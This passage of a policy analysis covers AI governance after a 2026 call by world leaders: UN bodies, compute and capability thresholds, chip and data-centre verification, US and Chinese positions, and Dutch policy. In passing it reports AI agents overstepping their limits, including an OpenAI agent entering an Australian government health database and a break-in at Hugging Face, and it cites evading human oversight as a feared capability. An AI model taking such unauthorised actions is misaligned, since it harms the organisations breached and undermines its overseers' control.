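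That is a poor basis for the institution the leaders describe. The Dialogue also meets on a fixed schedule, next on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. If a model crossed a threshold the week after, the Dialogue would not discuss it until a year later. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that the UN lacks the explicit institutional or legal authority to turn these discussions into action. The resolution provides no new money for a secretariat or inspectors, and it limits both bodies to non-military AI. That limit would be awkward because several of the abilities that worry governments involve making or using weapons. The panel can presumably write about a commercial model that helps terrorists, but a defence ministry's own model is outside its remit.

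The Dialogue's advantage is that it includes every country. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes how this makes the process legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. In January, the same policy institute's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue work towards a global framework for evaluating frontier AI. Such a framework would have been close to the standards that the leaders now want, but it is not among the four points.

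Governments will have a chance to change the mandates in September 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that both bodies come from. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, who chair the second Dialogue, have to prepare for it by seeking "common understandings on priority areas". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the first co-chairs reported continuing differences over the "institutional forms" of AI governance. On 23 November, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The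 Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

### Thresholds that count computation

Before an institution can convene states, someone has to set the thresholds. Legislators have so far preferred compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ training operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. The usual formula is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that the model learns from). The six comes from the arithmetic that each token requires. The model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct itself. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens,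 this gives:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵

The result is six times the EU's threshold but 60% of California's, which is 10²⁶. The developer would have to report serious incidents to the EU but, if it trained the model no further, would have no obligations to California for that model.

Ansari gives three reasons why computation is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people access to advanced chips. Computation can also be expressed as a number, so an official can tell that 6 × 10²⁵ operations is more than 10²⁵ without understanding the model.

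But that number is only loosely related to danger, and the relation keeps changing. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's figure tenfold, to 10²⁶, and reviewing it regularly. At that rate, growth would offset the increase in about twenty months. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a model below the threshold may be able to do what only models above it could do before.

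Developers can also get round a compute threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation) or by spreading the work over several countries with separate reporting rules. This could go unnoticed, because the EU relies on figures that companies report themselves, and Ansari found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them.

### Thresholds that measure ability

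Capability thresholds are closer to what governments fear than compute thresholds are. A health minister cares whether a model can help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous pathogen, rather than how much computation went into the model. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean letting people try to make one. Testers use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks, and then somebody has to judge what the results imply about how much the model would help someone make a real pathogen.

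A judgement about a model's capabilities can also go out of date while the model stays the same. A user may connect it to better tools, or run a thousand copies that exchange information, and get results that no test of a single copy would have predicted. A developer can count computation in advance, but a capability test needs a finished or nearly finished model, which may already be vulnerable to theft or in use inside the company.

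AI companies now make these judgements themselves, as a recent decision at Anthropic shows. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it already treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

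Anthropic set the threshold, chose the evidence and decided whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, and it would have borne the consequences of a different decision. Its conclusion may well be right, but no government had agreed that the threshold was in the right place. If the company had decided that the model could help make a novel weapon, no international rule would have required it to tell anyone outside the countries whose laws apply to it, and no institution would have called a meeting to discuss it.

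Heads of AI companies have asked governments to take over part of this job. At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models themselves. He also proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This order seems sensible because governments that already prohibit biological weapons would only have to agree on when a model helps to make one.

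It is probably most practical to use both kinds of threshold for different purposes. Computation is easy to count and can determine which models an evaluator has to test. The test results can then determine whether states should meet. EU law already partly follows this approach, since its 10²⁵ threshold is only a presumption. A company may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may put a smaller model under the stricter rules if its abilities justify it.

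### The promise made in Seoul

Governments had already promised shared thresholds at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 27 governments and the EU signed a ministerial statement pledging to agree on when a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the abilities they had in mind: evading human oversight, acting autonomously without explicit human permission, and helping non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would set thresholds at which risks become severe.

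Several companies later published their thresholds, though some of these have become weak, but the governments did not publish any. Their next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without a shared list, and in September of that year the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was still asking for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". The safety institutes' manual of July 2026 contains no pass mark either.

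The United States signed the Seoul statement, as did nine of the twenty countries that launched the call two years later, including the Netherlands, Germany and Kenya. In the call, their leaders mention capability thresholds as though someone had already set them, and do not mention the promise made in Seoul. The Hugging Face break-in would have been an obvious first case for a working threshold on autonomous action without permission.

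Governments may have stopped pursuing thresholds because setting one is politically uncomfortable. A minister who agrees to a threshold also accepts every model below it, and will have to explain that decision if one of those models does serious harm. Ministers can avoid this blame by leaving the decision to companies. A new institution would not remove the difficulty, but it could help ministers share the responsibility.

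### Following the chips

Verification becomes essential if states ever agree to limit development, because no government will hold its own companies back if it suspects that another government is cheating. Five days before the call, Guterres warned that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

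Most proposals focus on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides the inspectors' work into three jobs: tracking new chips as they leave the factory, finding hidden existing chips, and making sure that known data centres follow the rules.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the special memory these processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines. An institution could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

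Existing chips are harder to track. The research institute Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an agency with inspectors and access to sales records would do better. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and several million chips have no known owner.

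Records can also be wrong or forged. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), written with American export controls in mind, describes two checks that governments could introduce soon. An official can ask for a live video tour of the data centre where the chips should be, or ask the buyer to send back specific, randomly chosen chips at short notice, which is difficult if the buyer has smuggled them to another country. Both checks detect violations, which somebody else then has to act on.

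### Inspecting data centres

Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in roughly 29 days. The example model, which needs 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would take just under six months. A government could therefore train such a model secretly in a building that satellites might miss. If 1% of the world's frontier chips went missing, they would fill twenty buildings of that size.

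Inside a known data centre, inspectors can compare the chips with the register, install cameras, measure the electricity and network traffic, and have part of a declared training run repeated to see whether the results match. In the worst case, they can confirm that the power is off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures are enough for sites that inspectors can enter. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, because as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, the data centres needed get smaller and look more like ordinary buildings.

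The analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that would probably stall a real negotiation. An inspector with enough access to rule out a secret training run may also see a company's most valuable methods, and possibly a government's classified work.

### Checks in the hardware and the cloud

Other proposals would reduce the need for inspectors by letting equipment do the measuring. Ansari examined 20 such mechanisms and rated how ready each one was. The five for monitoring differ widely:

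| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Misses private data centres and customers who use several providers | Usable now |
| Electricity monitoring | Large computing sites and long periods of heavy use | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation | Usable now for a rough picture |
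| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are training an AI model | Nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work | Usable now with cooperative providers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | A customer whom one provider refuses can go to another | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | No working prototype | Needs research and development |

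The workload classifiers reached 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but with customers who had no reason to hide it, whereas a state breaking an agreement would have a strong reason to do so. H100 chips already contain counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could access them through the chip's control software.

Proper meters would be much more useful, since they could report computation from a data centre that no inspector visits. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of them into use, or five and a half years at best. The checks a treaty would need most are therefore the least ready. They also depend on the cooperation of a small group of chipmakers, which may grow during that time.

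*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining six layers of checks, some on the chips, some around them and some involving people, such as protected channels for whistleblowers. No layer has to be perfect, because a government that falsified its electricity readings would also have to deceive the network monitors and rely on every engineer involved to stay silent. Chip registers, inspections of declared sites and whistleblower programmes could start sooner than the meters, so it would be unwise to wait for the meters before starting them.

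None of these checks reveals what a model can do. Even a perfect meter would measure only the number of operations used in training, and two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations could differ in whether they can design a virus. An institution that convenes states over capability thresholds would therefore need evaluators with the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic. That access would need legal backing in the countries where the companies work. The evaluators could use chip records and inspections to decide which data centres to visit.

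## The absence of the United States and China

Evaluators would need that legal backing mainly in the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, but neither government signed the call. Britain, Japan, India and France also had not signed when the Dutch government published it, though France had joined by 24 September.

Stanciuc reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global AI agreement of his own during the coming British presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The reasons for Japan's and India's absence are less clear. Støre collected signatures within days and partly by text message, so the two governments may only have lacked the time to decide. Japan's absence is a little surprising, since the country chaired the G7 when the group wrote its code of conduct for AI developers.

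### The American position

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown a week before the call came out. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He called warnings about AI exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

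Trump repeated this position in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, calling international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and saying he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. He also said that the people now warning that AI would kill everyone were the same people who had warned about global warming, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

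*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible so that the United States keeps its lead. If the winner of that contest does take everything, even a short delay is dangerous. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger, and he wants to keep American chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. But he would use the American lead to give safety research more time, because winning is worth little if the winner can't control what it has built.

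Trump's government accepts some state power over AI companies but objects to slowing AI development and to giving other countries a say. In a post after Amodei's essay, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" but also boasted of his administration's criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and he singled out Amodei by name. Roytburg adds that the administration had already stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

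### The Chinese position

The Chinese foreign ministry's remark about fearmongering came a week before the launch, so it was not a reply to the call. On 14 September, a journalist asked the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about Amodei's essay, which warned of a Chinese lead. Guo answered that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He presented China as a supporter of global governance.

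On the same day, Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates their classification of AI risks and recommends countermeasures (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). The head of the Ministry of State Security had also called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. A year earlier, a vice foreign minister had told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*). According to the Irish Times, China does not oppose international oversight within the UN (2026, *Are global controls needed for AI?*).

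A government with these positions could have signed most of the call. Evaluator access may have been an obstacle, since China would be promising to let qualified outsiders examine its companies' models without knowing who those outsiders would be. China may also not have wanted to sign a text that mostly European leaders had already written. Both explanations are guesses.

### What the Security Council heard

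France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and called the meeting of the 23rd. It argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, for instance in biology and chemistry. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's abilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks.

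Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). According to Xinhua, he also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Bengio wanted a shared definition of AI incidents. He also asked for licences for frontier AI, which went further than the leaders had two days earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The organisers had also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, but *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), the Chinese-language report of the meeting, lists only four invited speakers: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

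Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", and he offered allies a share in the benefits instead. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Russia's representative said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls.

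Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards.

The United States, China and Russia each have a veto in the Security Council, so the Council cannot create the institution the leaders want if the United States objects. The General Assembly has no veto and can set up new bodies, as it did with the scientific panel, but it cannot force a state to admit inspectors.

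Three days after the meeting, the United States and China announced their own arrangement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The day before the announcement, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's attitude.

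The one-page Chinese statement had few details, so it is hard to say what the channel will do. Still, both governments accepted that they need to talk to each other about AI incidents, which is part of what the leaders had asked of governments, though they evidently preferred to do so bilaterally rather than with twenty other countries.

### The bills in Congress

In mid-September, Garekar described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought that major AI safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. By 4 December, members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they contain:

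- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised version.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

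If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the United States would have a stricter rule on releases than the EU, without having signed the call. This is unlikely to happen soon, because a president can veto a bill and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. But the bills show that some American politicians disagree with the White House, and a later president or Congress may want an international standard to build on.

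### Can the call change anything without them?

The Norwegian minister Micaelsen, who had answered "You may well ask" when NRK wanted to know what a call changes, added that "there is no other solution" when a few companies in a few countries lead the research. This explains why Norway tried, but it doesn't show that the attempt will work. The case that it won't has three steps:

1. International rules bind only the governments that accept them.
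2. The governments of the countries where companies build most frontier models have not accepted these.
3. Therefore the call changes nothing about how those companies build and use their models.

The call itself contains no binding rules, so the argument is really about whatever rules the signatories might make later. The starting point is right about treaties, since a state has no duties under a treaty it hasn't joined. But companies are not states, and an American company that sells a model in Germany has to obey the law there whether or not Washington likes it. It is also true that neither government has signed, although California already regulates the companies on its territory. (An American signature would not have guaranteed much either, as the unkept promise from Seoul showed.)

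The conclusion follows only if foreign governments cannot influence a company. The signatories have some ways to do so, though each has its limits.

**Access to the EU market.** The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained, and the Commission can fine a foreign company or order it to withdraw a model. The AI Office sent formal questions to model developers in August and then investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, which is good evidence that this power reaches American companies. But a company can stay out of Europe if the rules cost it more than it earns there. The more useful its models are, the more its absence would hurt European hospitals and businesses, and the Commission knows this. It is also unclear how far EU law covers a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California. The EU had these powers before the call, so the call's effect is limited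 to what it adds to them, for instance if Canada or Australia adopts similar rules and a company would have to give up several markets at once to avoid them.

The Dutch company ASML makes chip-printing machines, using mirrors and lasers from the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. Both countries signed the call, and in theory they could refuse to supply the factories that make chips for an uncooperative developer, but this would be a clumsy way to enforce a testing rule. The developers already have millions of chips, so a ban on new machines would take years to affect them. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines to China, so the Dutch government has less to threaten China with. Using the same threat against American companies would mean cutting off TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips for nearly everyone, and the United States could retaliate because ASML's machines contain American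 parts. The supply chain is more promising as a place to register chips for a future agreement, though the leaders do not mention chips.

Companies can do much of what the leaders ask while their government objects. Altman and Amodei went to the Security Council to ask for common standards, and Anthropic let METR into its offices although no law required it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU's Code of Practice. But companies can change their minds, and one that cooperates with foreign governments may have to fear its own, given what Trump wrote about his power over the industry. The Chinese developers have made no comparable offer. Not all American executives agree, either. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown, though his company earns more when others train models faster.

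Countries can apply their own laws to damage that foreign AI companies cause on their territory. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia signed the call, but it would not need an international agreement to investigate a break-in at one of its own ministries or to sue for the damage. The risk of legal action gives foreign companies a reason to be careful. However, legal action after a disaster comes too late to prevent it, and an Australian court can't easily compel a company in San Francisco to hand over its logs.

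### Agreements that began without the great powers

The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to starting with whichever countries are willing. The treaty opened for signature in 1968. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons by then, did not join until 1992, and the treaty became much stronger once they did. But the comparison makes the call look stronger than it is, because the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated the treaty and belonged to it from the beginning.

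The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines is a closer match. Canada and Norway helped lead the campaign for it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, most countries that once made these mines have stopped. The treaty proved weak when members felt threatened by a country outside it. Finland, Estonia and Latvia left around the start of 2026 because of the danger from Russia. All three signed the call a few months later.

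Mines also differ from AI in that a country that clears its minefields is safer at once, even if its neighbour does nothing. Testing every model developed on its own territory gives a country little protection from an agent that escapes in California, as Albanese's announcement showed. The signatories can partly protect themselves by testing what their citizens buy and repairing their own software, but the danger from training and internal use abroad remains.

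The call could help to bring about tests of the products that companies sell in signatory countries and better reports about incidents there, so the claim that it changes nothing is too strong. But it can't by itself give anyone a right to inspect a data centre in Texas or Shanghai, and it can't stop the two leading countries from racing each other. Amodei worries most about this race, and he says that pacing AI development worldwide will require cooperation with China.

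### The criticism that the leaders asked for too little

The Future of Life Institute considered the call a good beginning that left out the most urgent step. Brakel (2026), who directs the institute's policy work, wrote its direct reply to the leaders, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. Brakel welcomed their acknowledgement that companies cannot manage the risks alone, then made three further demands.

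He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers know how to make it safe. This follows from the institute's view that if AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them, a test at release comes after most of the important decisions have been made. A limit would directly address the speed of development, which the leaders avoided doing.

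A rule limiting the use of AI in AI research would also be hard to write. METR's study of Anthropic showed that AI already speeds up research there, so much of what a regulator might want to limit is ordinary work. A ban on all AI help would stop research at every frontier company. A more realistic rule might require a person to approve each new training run, or set a maximum rate of improvement. But someone would have to measure that rate, and METR's estimate was very uncertain even with access similar to an employee's.

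Brakel also wants governments to spend more on hardware verification, the chip-based checks that could one day support an agreement between the United States and China. The signatories could act on this demand most easily, because they could fund the research now without US or Chinese approval. Chip meters will take years to develop.

His remaining demand is that governments not create a "liability shield", a law that protects companies from lawsuits over the harm their models cause. The leaders did not propose one. The worry is that companies will accept mandatory tests only if passing also protects them in court. A company with such protection would have less reason to look for dangers that the official tests miss, and the victims of a break-in might get no compensation. A company could answer that it needs to know which precautions are enough. As a compromise, courts could count a passed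 test as evidence of care but not as a complete defence.

Four days earlier, the institute's president had set out a longer list of proposals in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He called for licences before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He also wanted every country to bar companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements.

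The absence of American and Chinese signatures is a bigger problem for stronger demands. The EU can require test results before a company sells a model there, but limiting how an American company uses AI in its own research would require American inspectors or American consent. Aguirre proposes market exclusion as a way around this, which would work best if many large markets did it together. Of the proposals under discussion in December, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the institute wants because it limits capability growth and includes a liability rule, but it is still a draft in the parliament of a country whose president opposes both the call and a slowdown.

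### Innovation and the large companies

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic growth, had argued against restrictive AI rules in June at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He proposed "innovation sovereignty", the idea that a country should judge its independence by how much it can contribute to the next breakthroughs. He argued that governments should therefore make it easy for researchers to make discoveries and for companies to invest.

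The harm behind this argument is real. Amodei told the Security Council about a molecular machine, announced by Anthropic, that might provide a new way to edit genes. If a later model could find a treatment for a fatal disease, each month of delay would mean more deaths. People notice the victims of an accident more easily than the patients who would have lived if a drug had come sooner, so regulators tend to give those patients too little weight.

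But the argument is much stronger against a long pause than against what the leaders asked for. Tests take time, and a bad result may delay a release, but most of the testing can run alongside the developer's own preparations. Helberg was speaking about AI regulation in general, three months before the call, and before the break-in at Hugging Face. His argument also depends on the models doing what people want. A laboratory gains little from a faster research assistant if it can't trust the results, and one large accident could lead to far harsher rules than a testing requirement.

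Critics of the large companies object instead that controls would protect those companies from competition. Karpf, for example, complains that Amodei's plan would help Anthropic. If an outside evaluation cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to the cost of training a $1 billion model, but 50% to the cost of training a $10 million one. Large companies can also afford lawyers who know the regulator.

A threshold solves much of this problem by leaving small developers out, as the EU does for its strictest duties. It helps less when a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. That developer can test the model beforehand but can't monitor it or take it back afterwards, so a rule requiring continuous control would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. Those companies are mostly American. Xi has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI, and he would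 have good reason to see such a rule as an attempt to hold China back, even if it wasn't intended as one. If the signatories want China to join later, they will have to write standards that safe open models can meet, and be ready to say which models are too dangerous to publish.

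## Dutch AI policy before and after the call

The Netherlands already had a foreign policy on AI when Støre began collecting signatures. On 3 July 2026, eleven weeks before the launch, three members of the Dutch government sent *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* to the House of Representatives. They were Berendsen, the foreign minister, Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade and development cooperation, and Willemijn Aerdts, who is responsible for the digital economy and digital sovereignty. (Aerdts is a state secretary, roughly a junior minister, although the Dutch government calls her a minister in English.)

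### The July strategy

The ministers want Dutch and European companies to become more competitive in AI and people to use it responsibly and safely. They also want the country to depend less on foreign suppliers, which they call sovereignty. That aim includes securing access to the most advanced models, few of which come from Europe. They consider full independence neither feasible nor desirable, so they would end the riskiest dependencies and invest where the Netherlands is already hard to replace, above all in chipmaking machines.

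They are vaguer about agreements on advanced models. They write that AI develops faster than states can agree on its responsible use, partly because the main players want different things and partly because the work is fragmented across a growing number of international forums. The Netherlands will seek agreements on safe development, access, transparency and crisis response. It will also work with like-minded countries to explore "compute governance", meaning rules and supervision for the powerful computing facilities that AI depends on. Digital Government's *Government launches international strategy for responsible AI* (2026), an official English summary, gives the misuse of advanced models as one reason for international agreements.

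The ministers worried mainly about criminals and hostile states using AI, and mentioned unpredictable AI systems only in passing. They did not ask for mandatory testing before release or for shared incident reports. This is partly because OpenAI's agents did not set up their second message board until five days later.

In December 2024 the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator also played down the danger of AI acting on its own, calling the chance that it would affect national security "very small". On 25 September 2026 Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, quoted this assessment to five members of the government and asked whether the break-in at Hugging Face had led them to revise it (Nicolaï 2026, *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*). He also asked which Dutch or European authorities could detect, investigate and if necessary immediately stop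 an AI system that is dangerous because of its own behaviour, without a hostile person directing it. Probably no Dutch authority could do this if the system ran on a server in California.

### Jetten and the safety institute

The proposal that Jetten backed in September came from Laurens Dassen, the leader of Volt, a small pro-European party. Dassen published a paper on 18 June about how politicians should steer AI. On 16 September, during the annual budget debate, he used other leaders' speaking time to ask for their support. Most responses were jokes about Jetten, who uses AI for his social media posts, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026). Dassen complained that his colleagues were treating a transformative technology as a bit of fun.

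Henri Bontenbal, the leader of the Christian Democrats, took Dassen more seriously. He doubted that a budget debate was the right occasion to discuss AI, but promised to back a separate debate if Dassen requested one. He also supported a Dutch AI safety institute, possibly shared with countries such as Germany and France.

Jetten backed the proposal for an AI safety institute the next day. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported that he preferred to set it up with France, Britain and Germany, and that he wanted to talk to like-minded countries at the UN about much tighter "guardrails and rules" for AI. The Hague Insider described his cabinet that week as a minority government. Jetten therefore needed opposition votes, which gave him a reason to support a small party's inexpensive proposal.

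The ministers had already written in July that they were exploring whether a Dutch institute was desirable and feasible, given the existing bodies that advise the government on AI. Jetten went further by saying he wanted one.

Interest in the subject crossed the usual party lines. On 10 September, Stoffer, of the conservative Protestant SGP, sent the government questions about Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and a colleague's warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Aerdts (2026) replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*. Before the summer, a parliamentary committee that normally examines public spending had asked at what point the government would stop AI development or regulate it further. Aerdts (2026) began her answer of 16 June, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, by observing that AI is getting better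 at more and more tasks step by step. Such gradual progress makes it harder to choose a point at which to intervene, because no stage stands out as the obvious one.

### Why the Netherlands signed

Jetten explained in a post on X why he signed. He wrote that AI brings great risks and that a small number of companies and countries now decide its direction. He wanted this to become "different and fairer", with governments setting the course together. *Doodeng* ("Terrifying", 2026), an attack on Jetten from the right-wing opinion site Dagelijksestandaard.nl, quotes the post.

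His reasons concern power at least as much as safety. Testing for dangerous abilities doesn't by itself spread influence over AI more widely, but an agreement among twenty governments might give a country like the Netherlands some say over companies it can't regulate alone. This was the sovereignty aim from July, pursued in a different way. Signing was also easy for the Netherlands because no Dutch company builds a frontier model, so the costs of testing would fall on companies elsewhere.

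The call fits less well with the ministers' promise in the July strategy to look critically at new multilateral initiatives and try to reduce duplication. The text their prime minister signed in September might lead to another international institution. However, the leaders also asked to build on existing mechanisms, which gives the Dutch an argument for improving an existing body.

### The letter of 6 November

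On 6 November, Aerdts sent parliament a 28-page vision letter setting out the government's wider plans for AI. In it, the cabinet wrote that AI is already changing society and that choices made now will determine how much influence the Netherlands keeps over the technology (Kabinet, 2026). Aerdts said that "we do want to decide for ourselves which direction we take", as quoted in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

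The safety measures mostly protect Dutch users and networks. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) lists an action programme for long-term digital resilience and an initiative called Prometheus, which develops AI-powered defences against hackers. The government also plans to limit uses of AI that it considers harmful, with the EU's AI Act as the legal framework, and to consult the public in 2027 and 2028 about what AI should and should not do. These measures might better protect a hospital against an attack by a swarm of agents, but its managers would know no more about the model behind the attack.

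The €120 million in the headline is for Dutch participation in a single EU-wide AI project. The government had already set the money aside in September, and it becomes available in 2027. Aerdts did not divide it between safety and industry. She wrote that infrastructure, talent and research need more "targeted and structural investment", but the letter gives no other funding figure. Dassen called the letter a "toothless tiger" and said that AI could not be a top priority without a budget.

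Dassen has a point, although the government may still provide some of the missing figures. It plans to publish its proposals for computing power and data centres in the first quarter of 2027. It had already committed €71 million to an AI factory in Groningen, a computing centre for companies, researchers and public bodies. The centre will cost just over €200 million, including contributions from the region and the European Commission. But these are plans for using and building AI, and Dassen's complaint applies more strongly to the safety institute.

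The government was still exploring whether to set up the institute. Compared with July, the letter added the UK's AI Security Institute as a model and December as the due date for an advisory report. The institute would identify and deal with new risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but it had no budget or starting date. Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became its institute, nearly as much as the entire Dutch contribution to the EU project.

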